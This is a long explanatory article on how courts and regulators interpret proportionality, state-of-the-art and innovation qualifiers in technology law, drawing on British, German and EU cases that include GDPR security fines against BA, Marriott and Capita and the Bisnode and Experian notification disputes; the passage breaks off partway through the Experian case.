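# How courts and regulators interpret proportionality, state-of-the-art and innovation clauses in technology law

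## What qualifying clauses are and who gives them meaning

Laws on the safety of technology rarely list everything a company must do. A legislature usually states a broad duty, such as keeping personal data secure or selling only safe machines, and adds qualifiers that limit or adjust how much the duty requires. For example, measures must be "appropriate", or "proportionate" to the risk, or must reflect the "state of the art". Qualifiers appear in laws on data protection, product safety, medical devices, online platforms and, most recently, the most capable AI models. Their meaning is seldom clear from the statute, so companies, standards bodies, regulators and courts settle it, often years after the law takes effect.

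### A duty with and without a qualifier

Two British duties on safety at work differ mainly in a qualifier. Under regulation 5(1) of *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998*, "Every employer shall ensure that work equipment is maintained in an efficient state". Under section 2(1) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an employer must protect its employees' health, safety and welfare at work, but only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Without "so far as is reasonably practicable", section 2(1) would require the employer to achieve a result, as regulation 5(1) does, and the reason for any failure would be irrelevant.

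The absence of those words decided *Stark v Post Office* (2000), a Court of Appeal case on an earlier version of the equipment rule with identical wording. In July 1994 a postman in Hull was on his delivery round when part of his bicycle's front brake snapped and jammed the wheel, throwing him over the handlebars. The trial judge dismissed his claim, finding that the Post Office had not been negligent and that even "a perfectly rigorous examination would not have revealed this defect". On appeal, the Post Office's barrister asked the judges to read a qualifier into the rule, first "where possible" and then "as far as is reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Waller refused, and the Post Office had to pay damages. The drafter had used a phrase that the House of Lords had treated as absolute since a 1949 case about a lift, so the lack of a qualifier looked deliberate.

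The qualifier would have given the Post Office a defence, though not a certain one. The bicycle was in its fourteenth year, the Post Office had a loose policy of replacing bicycles after ten years, and the trial judge found that doing so would have prevented the accident. The parties would then have argued about whether replacing every bicycle on time was worth the money.

### Four kinds of qualifier

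"So far as is reasonably practicable" belongs to the qualifiers of cost and feasibility, which excuse a company from measures that are impossible or too expensive for what they achieve. In the plain wording of East Devon District Council's *Quick Guide Health and safety overview*, an employer balances the degree of risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of reducing it. (British courts tilt that balance towards safety, through a test of gross disproportion.)

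A technical benchmark ties a legal duty to the level of technical development at a given time. Under the German Atomic Energy Act, an applicant for a reactor licence must take every precaution that is necessary according to current science and technology. The required level of precaution rises as knowledge grows, without parliament having to amend the Act.

Balancing qualifiers list the factors a company must consider without saying how much weight each one carries. Under Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation that processes personal data must choose "appropriate" security measures, taking into account the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the nature and purpose of the processing and the risk to people. Cost and the state of the art, which is a technical benchmark, are only two of the factors. A qualifier that adjusts a company's obligations to the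 risk, the cost or the company's size is a proportionality clause.

Innovation clauses make protecting or promoting innovation a purpose of the law, a duty under it or a limit on it. The EU's AI Act names support for innovation among its purposes. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires the data protection regulator to have regard to the desirability of promoting innovation. A purpose mostly helps judges choose between possible readings of another provision. A duty on a regulator may also give a company a ground for challenging a decision in which the regulator ignored that duty.

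### Two meanings of proportionality

A proportionality clause limits what the company owes. EU law also has a general principle of proportionality, which limits what a public authority may do, whether or not the statute contains the word. The standard statement of the principle comes from the Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), in which drug makers attacked an EU ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. The test has three steps:

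1. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it can actually help to achieve a legitimate aim.
2. It must be necessary. If several suitable measures exist, the authority must pick the least onerous.
3. It must not be excessive: the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

If an online service is ordered to close because of a flaw that a software update would fix, the order is suitable, since closure removes the flaw, but it fails at the second step. The test covers financial burdens as well as bans. In the same year, the Court applied it to a levy on cereals, in a judgment available on BAILII, a free case law database.

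The steps are strict as written, but the Court often applies them loosely. In the hormone case, it upheld the ban because the EU legislature had wide discretion in agricultural policy and only a "manifestly inappropriate" measure would be unlawful. According to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017), judges usually apply this lenient test to the EU's own acts but require member states to use the least restrictive means. Critics quoted in *Principle of Proportionality*, an entry in the Max-EuP encyclopedia of European private law, object that the Court neglects the third step altogether and under-protects individual rights.

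One dispute can involve both meanings. A company under investigation may argue first that it met its duty because its security measures were proportionate to the risk. If that argument fails, the company can still win on the argument that the authority breached its own duty by imposing a disproportionate fine.

### The German ladder of technical benchmarks

German lawyers have the most developed vocabulary for technical benchmarks, and it comes from a dispute over a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The state's higher administrative court thought that parliament should have laid down more concrete criteria for a technology involving plutonium, and it referred the question upwards. The answer came in the Federal Constitutional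 Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), where the judges compared three phrases a legislature can use. Later writers turned the comparison into a ladder:

| Benchmark | German term | What a court or agency has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | *allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik* | What most practitioners accept and have tested in use |
| State of the art | *Stand der Technik* | Which advanced techniques are available, even if most practitioners have not adopted them |
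| State of science and technology | *Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik* | What the latest research shows to be necessary, even if no supplier can yet deliver it |

Majority opinion among engineers is fairly easy to establish but lags behind new technology. The state-of-the-art standard removes that lag but requires judges and officials to settle technical controversies themselves. The Atomic Energy Act used the highest standard, above the state of the art. Some English translations blur the difference by calling both "state of the art".

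A safety measure meets a lower standard as it ages. Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, describes how a technique usually starts as research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, becomes a generally accepted rule as it spreads, and finally drops out of use. A company that installed the best equipment five years ago may therefore meet only a lower standard now, even if it has changed nothing. Schmitz also argues that the state of the art is an objective measure that does not depend on the individual company's means. On this reading, cost counts only if other words in the same provision bring it in. By contrast, EU law on industrial emissions uses the benchmark "best available techniques", and its definition of "available" includes cost.

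The farmer's case raised a constitutional objection to all such phrases. In a democracy, parliament must take the essential decisions itself, in language precise enough to bind the officials who apply it, and "necessary precaution" seemed to give those officials unlimited discretion. The Constitutional Court rejected the objection because parliament had taken the essential decision when it chose to permit nuclear power, including fast breeder reactors, under a licensing system. The court held that the precision the constitution requires depends on the subject, and that rigid limits in a fast-moving technical field "would impede rather than promote technical development" and would also weaken safety. The judges accepted that open wording created some legal uncertainty, but they called it a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" because officials had to tighten their requirements as knowledge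 grew.

They also accepted some physical risk, since the Act did not require absolute certainty that no accident would happen. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the graver the possible harm, the lower it had to be. The German environment ministry BMUV explains in *Constitution and Laws* that a licence may be granted only where science and technology practically rule out the harm. Cost is not part of this test. Open wording can therefore impose a very demanding duty, which is easy to forget when companies call a standard vague or campaigners call it toothless.

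### From the company to the court

The Constitutional Court acknowledged that, with open wording, the legislature passes the difficult task of deciding what the law requires to the agencies and, if somebody sues, to the judges. In practice, companies have to interpret the wording before either does. For example, from 2015 German law required operators of critical infrastructure, such as waterworks and power grids, to protect their computer systems in line with the "state of the art" but did not define the term.

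Operators had two years to choose their measures, and BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, required them to document those measures. Industry associations could propose a security standard for their sector, which BSI would approve or reject. The water sector obtained the first approval in August 2017. Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023) complained in a guideline for the IT security association TeleTrusT that nobody could tell what criteria the water sector had used to select its standards or BSI had used to approve them. Schmitz adds that an association has an interest in winning approval for what its members already regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art. The TeleTrusT guideline may also reflect its contributors' interests, since some of them worked for firms that sell security products.

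This process produced differing readings. BSI says the state of the art can be determined from existing national or international standards, or from models that have proved themselves in practice. That is close to the lowest level of the ladder, which the Constitutional Court had distinguished from the state of the art precisely because the latter needs neither general recognition nor practical confirmation. TeleTrusT sets a higher bar, defining the state of the art as the best performance available on the market, according to slides LSZ (2025) put online. An operator with a conventional but ageing system might satisfy BSI's version and fail TeleTrusT's. A judge who had to choose between them would be the last to consider the question, and would already have the operator's files, the sector standard and the regulator's approval in evidence.

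### Proof, review and presumption

How much a qualifier helps a company depends heavily on procedure, including the burden of proof, which determines which side loses if a point is not proved. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a defendant in a criminal case has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. In February 1975 an MP asked the government to put this burden on the prosecution, but the minister, Harold Walker, refused. According to Hansard (1975), the record of parliamentary debates, he reasoned that such defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable as part of the duty itself. An employer who has not done this will have little evidence to give the court.

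Changing who must prove what can transform a duty without changing its text. The injured postman had to prove only that the brake failed and that the failure hurt him. In 2013 Parliament removed the right to sue for breach of such rules, unless regulations expressly provide for it. The *Explanatory Notes, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* give the government's reason, which was that employers were paying compensation even when they had done everything reasonable. A postman who had the same accident today would have to prove negligence, and on the judge's findings he would lose. The equipment rule remains absolute, and the authorities can still prosecute a breach.

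The standard of review is how closely a court checks the judgment of a company or a regulator. In the bicycle case, the judges decided for themselves what the rule required. German courts have reviewed nuclear safety decisions less closely. In 1985 the Federal Administrative Court ruled on the planned reactor at Wyhl that judges may not replace the executive's assessment of disputed science, or of the resulting risk, with their own. Two decades later, opponents of another reactor had to address that ruling in a court filing published by IPPNW, a physicians' organisation that campaigns against nuclear weapons and nuclear power. When courts review decisions this lightly, the regulator's reading of a benchmark is close to final, whether it favours the company or the people living nearby.

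Presumptions move the argument to an even earlier stage. *Safe use of work equipment*, a code of practice from the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator, has special legal status. An employer who follows its advice does enough to comply with the law, and a defendant who did not follow it must show that they complied some other way. Similarly, in EU product law, a product that follows a harmonised standard, a type of European technical standard, is presumed to comply with the law that the standard supports. A regulator who disagrees then has to show that the product falls short. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann expects harmonised standards to do the same for AI by turning state-of-the-art techniques into accepted practice. The committee that writes the standard then has much of the power over what a qualifier means.

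German lawyers presume, until someone shows otherwise, that the national DIN standards express the generally accepted rules of technology. This presumption covers only that benchmark, so a company whose duty refers to the state of the art needs more than a DIN certificate to show compliance.

### Five questions for every case

Cases about brakes, personal data and online marketplaces have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable:

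1. **Who applied the qualifier first?** Whoever reads it first, whether a company, a committee or a regulator, usually sets the terms for everyone who follows.
2. **Who had to prove what?** This includes any presumption in the company's favour and how closely the court was willing to look.
3. **What was the benchmark?** It may be common practice, the best product on the market or the latest research, and the date at which the court measures it can matter as much as the level.
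4. **Did cost count?** If so, the cost may be that of the particular company or of a typical one, and the law may weigh it evenly against the risk or tilt the scale.
5. **What happened in the end?** A regulator's first decision is often not the final one, so the answer has to take in appeals, reduced fines and rules that a court struck down.

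## Data security under the GDPR: appropriate measures and reduced fines

Regulators and courts regularly apply the balancing qualifiers in Article 32 of the GDPR after data breaches. The article requires organisations to take account of "the state of the art" and "the costs of implementation" when choosing measures that achieve "a level of security appropriate to the risk". It mentions encryption and regular testing only as examples to adopt where appropriate. An approved code of conduct or certificate is one element of proof, so it carries less weight than a harmonised standard, which creates a presumption of compliance. Britain kept the article after leaving the EU, so British regulators and courts interpret nearly the same words.

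Cost is therefore a factor from the start. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, it should be considered in relation to the risks and the nature of the data.

### The hacked tax agency

On 15 July 2019 Bulgarian media reported that somebody had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computer system and published personal data from it online. The attack affected more than six million people, in a country of about seven million. Several hundred of them sued. One, identified in court papers as VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that criminals would misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. The agency produced documents to show that it had taken all necessary precautions. The Administrative Court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved any failure in the agency's security. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme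 Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to apply Article 32. The Court of Justice answered on 14 December 2023 in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023).

The Court refused to treat the breach, despite its scale, as proof that the security was inadequate. Article 32 sets up a system for managing risk, not eliminating it. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that their measures are appropriate, and the Court reasoned that this requirement would make no sense if they had to prevent every breach.

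A court must assess security measures in two stages. It first identifies the risks of a breach and the possible consequences for people, considering how likely and how severe they are. It then checks whether the measures fit those risks, given the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purposes of the processing. In a case about a hospital, for example, a judge would first consider how easily someone could steal patient records and how much the theft would harm patients, and then look at the access controls the hospital had bought and what better ones would have cost.

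The organisation has some discretion in choosing its measures, but courts review them closely, far more closely than German courts review nuclear licences. A judge must look beyond how the organisation intended to comply and examine what the measures were, how staff applied them and what effect they had in practice. A well-written security policy is therefore no defence if nobody follows it.

The organisation must prove that its security measures were adequate, which reverses the rule that had defeated VB in Sofia. The Court said that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove the measures inadequate. It also thought that knowing they will have to justify their security gives organisations a reason to do everything in their power to get it right. An organisation cannot meet this burden simply by commissioning an expert report. National judges need not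 always order a report, because a recent review by an independent authority may make it superfluous, and they may not treat a favourable report as conclusive.

A criminal's involvement does not excuse an organisation unless the organisation proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A claimant's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage, but the claimant must show that the fear is well founded.

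The Court described the duty as one to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible". Taken literally, that phrase leaves little room to consider cost, yet the same judgment lists cost among the factors in the second stage of the test. The better reading is probably that cost can justify choosing one adequate measure over another, but can much less easily justify leaving a known risk unaddressed. The Court did not have to decide this point, because applying the test to the agency was a task for the Bulgarian court.

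### Missing measures and their price

In June 2018 an attacker logged in to the network of British Airways (BA) with the password of an employee of Swissport, a cargo contractor, in Trinidad and Tobago. BA's own policy required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) for all remote access, but 13 of the 243 applications on its remote access system lacked it. The attacker broke out of the restricted area meant for contractors and found the password of an administrator with almost unlimited rights, which BA had stored in plain text. For 15 days, card details that customers typed into BA's website also went to the attacker. BA learned of the breach from a third party. The attacker may have reached the data of about 429,612 people.

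The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, identified measures that would have stopped or limited each step of the attack. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020), multi-factor authentication and its alternatives were "readily available and mature solutions" that BA could have adopted "without excessive cost". Several other tools came with the Microsoft operating system that BA already used. To show what was known at the time, the ICO cited guidance published before the attack, including its own 2014 advice and a 2016 note by the US standards institute NIST. The ICO discussed cost in a sentence or two and published no price for any measure.

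BA objected that the ICO was setting too high a standard with the benefit of hindsight, that the attack was sophisticated, and that airlines should not have to meet the same security standards as other industries. The ICO accepted some of this, agreeing that it must not reason purely from hindsight, that a breach is not always an infringement, and that BA did not have to adopt every measure on the list. It also dropped some earlier findings, including one on data protection by design, and shortened the infringement period by more than two months.

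BA argued that it had assessed the risk and judged multi-factor authentication unnecessary for the application in question, but it could no longer find the assessment. The ICO concluded that nobody could tell whether BA had considered the risk, the state of the art or the cost. A company that wants to rely on cost needs a record made at the time showing that it weighed the cost.

Hackers entered the reservation system of Starwood, another hotel group, in 2014, two years before Marriott bought it, and stayed there until September 2018. The breach exposed an estimated 339 million guest records. The ICO found that Marriott had not adequately monitored privileged accounts and databases, had not locked down critical servers, and had encrypted some passport numbers but left more than five million others unencrypted. The ICO made no finding against Marriott for incomplete multi-factor authentication,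 because the company had received compliance reports wrongly stating that it was in place.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta's Irish company €91 million in September 2024, after Meta had stored some users' passwords in readable form on its internal systems. Companies usually store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version from which nobody can easily recover the original. Hashing is decades old and costs almost nothing, so Meta had little defence based on either the state of the art or expense. The fine also covered Meta's failure to report and document the breach properly, so only part of the €91 million was for the security failure.

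The missing measures were more expensive at Capita, a British outsourcing company that administers pensions for hundreds of schemes. On 22 March 2023 an employee downloaded a malicious file, and Capita's software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes. The attacker took over an administrator account in about four and a half hours, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the computer. By 31 March the attacker had stolen data on 6.6 million people and tried to deploy ransomware on more than a thousand machines. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) lists criminal records and financial data among the stolen information.

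Two protections would have slowed the attacker. Tiering confines each administrator account to one layer of the network, so a password stolen from a lower layer does not open the higher ones. Privileged access management grants administrator rights only when needed and for a limited time. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) discusses the state of the art and the costs of implementation under separate headings, so its reasoning is easier to follow than in BA's case. On the state of the art, the ICO relied on advice from Microsoft and from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had recommended tiering since 2018. It conceded that introducing both protections across a network like Capita's was "a complex, potentially costly, and resource-intensive task".

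The ICO still rejected Capita's argument about cost. It weighed the expense against the risk to millions of people, and held that a company of Capita's size and resources should go further than a smaller one. Penetration tests, in which hired experts simulate an attack, had revealed the gap to Capita in August 2022, January 2023 and February 2023. Capita introduced the foundations of tiering with Microsoft's help while recovering from the attack, and the ICO saw no practical reason why it could not have done so earlier. Capita had apparently never run a penetration test on the systems the data came from, although it had run 139 elsewhere in the business in a year.

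The ICO had more trouble finding a benchmark for the slow response, since no published standard sets how many hours a company may take to respond to an alert. It used Capita's own target of answering 95% of such alerts within an hour. Capita objected that this target was internal and deliberately ambitious, and that the regulator had exceeded its remit by commenting on it. The objection has some force, because a company that sets itself strict targets gives the regulator evidence to use against it. But Capita took 58 hours, which would have been too long under any plausible target. It had met its target for fewer than 30% of these alerts in every month since November 2022, and had one analyst on each shift.

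In both British cases with a full written record, the company first decided which security measures were appropriate, and the regulator then held it to what it had written down. The regulator relied on public guidance for points the company's documents didn't cover.

### How the fines shrank

Article 83 of the GDPR requires every fine to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". "Proportionate" here refers to the principle of proportionality, which binds the regulator. The maximum fine for a breach of Article 32 is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These limits double if the organisation has also broken one of the GDPR's basic principles, which include secure processing. In practice, final fines have been far below these limits and well below the regulators' initial figures.

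| Company | Amount first proposed or imposed | Final fine | Final as share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways | £183.39m (proposed 2019) | £20m (2020) | 11% |
| Marriott | £99m (proposed 2019) | £18.4m (2020) | 19% |
| Capita | £45m (proposed April 2025) | £14m (October 2025) | 31% |
| 1&1 Telecom | €9.55m (imposed 2019) | €900,000 (2020) | 9% |

Although the ICO issued BA's final fine during the pandemic, it took off only £4 million for Covid-19, out of a total cut of more than £163 million. It took off another £6 million, or 20%, for BA's conduct after the breach, such as telling customers promptly, offering to reimburse losses and cooperating with the investigation. It refused any discount for BA's spending on lawyers and forensic consultants, and it did not accept that the fine would cause financial hardship.

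The other £153 million came off before any of these discounts. The ICO had arrived at £183.39 million, about 1.5% of BA's turnover, partly by using an unpublished internal procedure that took turnover as a guide. BA argued that the procedure was unlawful, and the ICO agreed not to use it. The ICO then applied the general criteria in the GDPR and its own published policy, and decided that £30 million was appropriate, without giving a formula. BA complained that the lack of a clear method made the fine unpredictable. The ICO replied that the law does not entitle a company to know the exact sum in advance, and denied that it had used the old figure as the starting point for the new one. The final fine of £20 million was about 0.16% of BA's turnover.

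Marriott's fine was reduced in the same way. Slaughter and May's *Relief for British Airways*, written before the outcome, cites the proposed £99 million and raises the question of how the final figure would compare. The ICO started at £28 million and deducted 20%, then a further £4 million because of the pandemic, leaving £18.4 million.

By the time it fined Capita, the ICO had published guidance that ties the starting point for a fine to turnover. The parent company's maximum was 4% of the group's £2.42 billion turnover, or £96.9 million, and the ICO set the starting point at 40% of that, or £38.7 million. The pensions subsidiary faced a lower maximum of £48.4 million because it handled data on behalf of its clients, and its starting point was 65% of that, or £31.5 million. The ICO reduced the combined £70.2 million to £14 million after applying discounts for Capita's conduct, assessing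 whether the fines were proportionate and applying a reduction for settling. Capita had admitted in June 2025 that its security was inadequate, and after that it mainly contested the size of the penalties. It gave up its right to appeal as part of the settlement.

Capita's fine was about 0.58% of its turnover, more than three times BA's share, so the published method seems to have made fines heavier relative to company size. Per person affected, however, BA paid more, at about £47 compared with Capita's £2. Investors could absorb either fine. Professional Pensions' *Information Commissioner's Office fines Capita £14m for data breach* reports that Capita raised its forecast cash outflow for the year by the amount of the fine and left the rest of its guidance unchanged.

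### The call centre in Germany

In December 2019 Germany's federal data protection commissioner fined 1&1 Telecom, a phone and internet provider, €9.55 million for failing to check callers' identity properly. The breach involved one customer, whose former partner rang the call centre, pretended to be his wife and gave his name and date of birth. The agent told her his new phone number, and she used it to harass him. The commissioner said the fine was at the lower end of the possible range because 1&1 had cooperated.

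The company challenged the fine in the Regional Court in Bonn, which ruled in November 2020. The judges agreed with the regulator that 1&1 had breached its duty, since too many people know somebody's name and birthday for these to work as a password, but they cut the fine to €900,000. They found the company's fault slight because it had used the procedure for years without any objection and had not recognised the problem. There were no binding rules on how call centres should identify callers, so 1&1 had made a mistake about the law, though an avoidable one. The judges also considered the breach minor, since callers could not obtain data in bulk or reach sensitive items such as bank details and call records.

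The judges also criticised the method that German regulators had agreed for calculating fines, because it relied so heavily on turnover that a large company would pay an enormous sum for a small infringement. BA had made much the same complaint in London, with a similar result.

### Fault, turnover and the choice not to fine

Since then the Court of Justice has settled several points on which national courts disagreed. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, December 2023), the Berlin regulator had fined a property company about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. A Berlin court closed the case because the regulator had not identified a manager who was at fault. The Court of Justice held that a regulator can fine a company directly, without tracing the infringement to a named person, but only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. It is enough that the company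 could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew which rule it was breaking. An open-ended term like "appropriate" therefore protects a company from a fine only if even a careful company would have misread it. The Bonn court's ruling fits that rule, because it treated 1&1's avoidable mistake as a reason to reduce the fine but not to cancel it.

*ILVA* (C-383/23, February 2025) concerned a Danish furniture chain that had kept the data of at least 350,000 former customers for too long. The prosecutor asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about €200,000). A court in Aarhus considered only ILVA's own turnover, not that of the larger group that owned it, and imposed 100,000 kroner. The Court of Justice ruled that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole economic unit, including the parent. It added that the actual fine must reflect the gravity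 of the infringement and the other circumstances of the case, including the group's economic strength, because a fine that the group would barely notice would not deter it. The ICO took a similar approach when it used the parent's turnover for Capita's pensions subsidiary.

A regulator may also decide not to punish at all. In *Land Hessen* (C-768/21, September 2024), an employee of a German savings bank had looked up a customer's data several times without authorisation. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The regulator took no action, and the customer sued to make it act. The Court of Justice held that a regulator that finds an infringement must act where action is appropriate, necessary and proportionate to remedy it. Exceptionally, it may refrain where the organisation has already ended the infringement and made sure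 that it will not recur, so a company that responds quickly to a breach may avoid a sanction.

### Does the qualifier soften the duty or the fine?

This record may show that the qualifier weakens the sanction more than the duty. No company in the table escaped a finding of infringement by arguing that a measure was too new or too expensive, but every fine fell by more than two thirds.

The explanation fits less well, because the reductions in the fines mostly did not depend on the wording of Article 32. BA's fine fell mainly because the ICO abandoned a method of calculation. Capita's fell through the later steps of a published method, including the discount for settling. Only in the Bonn case did uncertainty about what Article 32 required directly reduce the fine, by making the company less at fault. BA and Capita could not argue this convincingly, because a policy had already set out what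 BA needed to do, and test reports had done the same for Capita.

Published fines are also a biased sample. Regulators announce penalties but say little about the cases they close because the security was adequate, and there must be some, since a breach alone doesn't prove an infringement. BA and Marriott each got findings dropped or narrowed, which suggests that the qualifier does reduce the duty in marginal cases. Most of the measures that the fined companies lacked were old and cheap. Capita's were expensive, but its own testers had asked for them. A company that had carefully documented its decision to do without a new and costly technique would be a much better test of the qualifier.

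Companies have a reasonable case for leniency when regulators set fines. BA argued that nobody can predict a fine when the duty is open-ended and the penalty policy is vague, and that heavy fines discourage companies from reporting breaches. It also argued that it was the victim of a crime and had acted quickly to protect its customers. It noted that Bulgaria's regulator had fined the tax agency €2.6 million for a breach that affected more than ten times as many people. Finally, it cited the ICO's statutory duty to consider economic growth, which is related to the innovation clauses.

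The ICO gave these points little weight. It thought that a discount for early notification would encourage reporting, and that a few fines from other countries, on different facts, proved nothing about BA's. Its answer on predictability was less persuasive, because it had just discarded a method that produced a figure nine times higher. The main argument against such reductions is that they weaken deterrence. A company that expects its fine to fall by two thirds or more has more reason to postpone an expensive project like Capita's, and only compensation claims, in which the company bears the burden of proof, partly offset this.

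### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed two sets of amendments in 2025, neither of which would rewrite Article 32 or the criteria for fines in Article 83. In May it proposed exempting organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of their data processing, unless the processing is likely to create a high risk. In November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. Organisations would have to report a breach to the regulator only if it was likely to create a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours instead of 72.

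Both proposals would still affect how the qualifiers work. With fewer reports, regulators would have fewer occasions to examine organisations' security. The records that smaller organisations could stop keeping normally include a general description of their security measures. If a customer sued after a breach, the organisation would still have to prove that those measures were appropriate, but with less documentation.

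## Exceptions to GDPR transparency: disproportionate effort and trade secrets

The duty to secure data under Article 32 varies with the risk and the cost. The GDPR's duties to inform people are more rigid, and a company that wants to do less usually has to show that an exception applies. One exception covers cases where informing people would take "disproportionate effort", and data traders in Poland and Britain relied on it to avoid writing to millions of people. Another protects trade secrets, and an Austrian credit-scoring company relied on it when a customer asked how its software had assessed her.

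### Telling people about data from elsewhere

Companies often get personal data from a public register, a business partner or a website that passes on its users' details. Article 14 of the GDPR requires a company that does so to tell the people concerned, normally within a month at most, who it is, which kinds of data it holds, where it got them, what it uses them for and what rights they have. People need this notice to use their other rights. For example, they can stop a company from using their data for direct marketing by objecting, but they first need to know that the company has their data.

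Under Article 14(5)(a), a company need not notify a person who "already has the information". Under point (b), it need not notify people if doing so "proves impossible or would involve a disproportionate effort", in particular where it processes data for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics. It must then protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information. The text does not specify whether the effort must be disproportionate to the company's budget, to the harm people suffer from not knowing, or to something else.

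### Bisnode and the Polish sole traders

The data company Bisnode had gathered more than 7.5 million records over 25 years, according to *Polish DPA's first fine*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Many of the records were about sole traders, who run a business in their own name and have to appear in a public register. Bisnode analysed the data and sold reports to clients. It emailed a notice to the traders whose email addresses it had and put a notice on its website for the rest. It had a postal address or phone number for most of the others, but decided that using them would take a disproportionate effort. It estimated that registered letters would cost about €8 million, a little over €1 per person. *Processing Publicly Available Data* (2019) reports Bisnode's claim that postage alone would exceed the previous year's turnover.

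In March 2019 the Polish data protection authority, UODO, fined Bisnode 943,470 złoty (about €220,000) and gave it three months to notify everyone it had not informed. The authority put the number of people affected at 6,671,368. According to Inside Privacy's *Polish supervisory authority issues GDPR fine for data scraping without informing individuals*, UODO accepted that the effort would be disproportionate where Bisnode would have to search other sources for contact details, but not where it already had an address or phone number. UODO also found the breach intentional because Bisnode had wanted to save money, so the cost argument counted against the company. Bisnode reportedly preferred deleting the records to notifying people by post.

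According to IAPP's *Polish court overturns DPA's first GDPR fine*, the Voivodeship Administrative Court in Warsaw held in December 2019 that "disproportionate effort" cannot mean financial or organisational burden, since protecting data always involves some. The exception applies only where informing people is possible in theory but so difficult that it borders on impossible. Bisnode had the contact details, so it did not qualify, and a notice on its website was not enough.

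Bisnode won on one point. The court annulled the part of the order that covered people who had since closed their businesses, because the authority had not checked whether Bisnode could still reach them. It also annulled the fine, because the number of people affected had helped to determine the amount. However, UODO's *The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the decision* (2023) notes that the Warsaw judges linked the missing addresses to the duty to keep data accurate and up to date. A company that argues it cannot notify people because their addresses are outdated may therefore have to justify keeping their records at all.

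Bisnode appealed over the traders whose businesses were still active or only suspended, but Poland's Supreme Administrative Court (Naczelny Sąd Administracyjny) ruled against it in September 2023 (*III OSK 2538/21*) and went further than the court in Warsaw. The judges reasoned that archiving, research and statistics all serve the public, so the exception covers only processing that does the same. Bisnode's commercial processing therefore fell outside it, whatever the cost of informing people. They added that if scale or cost counted, a company with millions of records could escape the duty while a small one had to pay for every letter, and people in the largest databases would have the weakest protection. They also rejected Bisnode's argument that the effort should be weighed against the harm to each trader, because failing to inform people already harms their rights.

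The point about scale is a good answer to a company that relies on its total costs, but a weaker one to a company that compares the cost of each letter with the benefit to its recipient, because that ratio does not improve as the database grows. The limit to public purposes is also open to doubt. The words "in particular" make the list of purposes illustrative, as the judges acknowledged, and recital 62 of the GDPR names the number of people as a factor. The judges did not discuss that recital, but their reading may be compatible with it, since it mentions the number in connection with archiving, research and statistics.

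Bisnode had asked the judges to refer the interpretation of the provision to the Court of Justice, including whether it matters that the postage could make a company insolvent. The judges declined because they considered the provision clear. Courts in other member states therefore remain free to read it differently.

Polish academics and lawyers criticised the decision from the start, according to Kacperek and Wolosiuk's *First fine imposed by the Polish DPA under the GDPR*. They objected above all to the lack of a clear interpretation of "disproportionate effort", and also asked how a company could notify so many people without excessive cost. The courts later interpreted the term and said that a business trading in personal data has to budget for the notices. The IAPP's article on the Warsaw ruling called it controversial to give sole traders the same protection as consumers.

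The authority's best evidence was the response of the people Bisnode had emailed. *GDPR Recap*, by the US law firm Kelley Drye, cites the authority's figure that 13% of them objected to the processing. The IAPP reports 682,000 people informed and just over 12,000 objections, which is less than 2%. Even on the lower figure, thousands of people objected once informed, and the people Bisnode had not informed did not know they could.

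### Experian and 51 million adults

Experian is best known in Britain as a credit reference agency, but its marketing arm holds profiles of about 51 million people, nearly the whole adult population. Each profile combines a name and address with up to 13 facts and up to 370 predictions, such as how likely the person is to own a car. The data come from public registers, from about 148 websites that offer discounts or prizes, and from Experian's credit reference business. Clients use the profiles to decide who to send advertising to by post.

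In October 2020 the ICO ordered Experian to send a notice directly to nearly everyone whose data it had obtained from somebody else, or to stop using the data. Experian appealed to the First-tier Tribunal. The head of its marketing business testified that notifying all the adults in the database would cost £16.9 million in printing, postage and in-house support, and that the total might reach £37.7 million with a call centre to handle the resulting queries. That business had made a profit of about £9 million in its most recent year.

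In *Experian Limited v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the First-tier Tribunal spared Experian most of the cost of notifying people without ruling on that cost. Someone who applies for a loan usually gets a privacy notice from the lender, which links to a notice shared by the credit reference agencies, which links to Experian's own information portal. The tribunal found this trail easy enough to follow, so these people already had the information.

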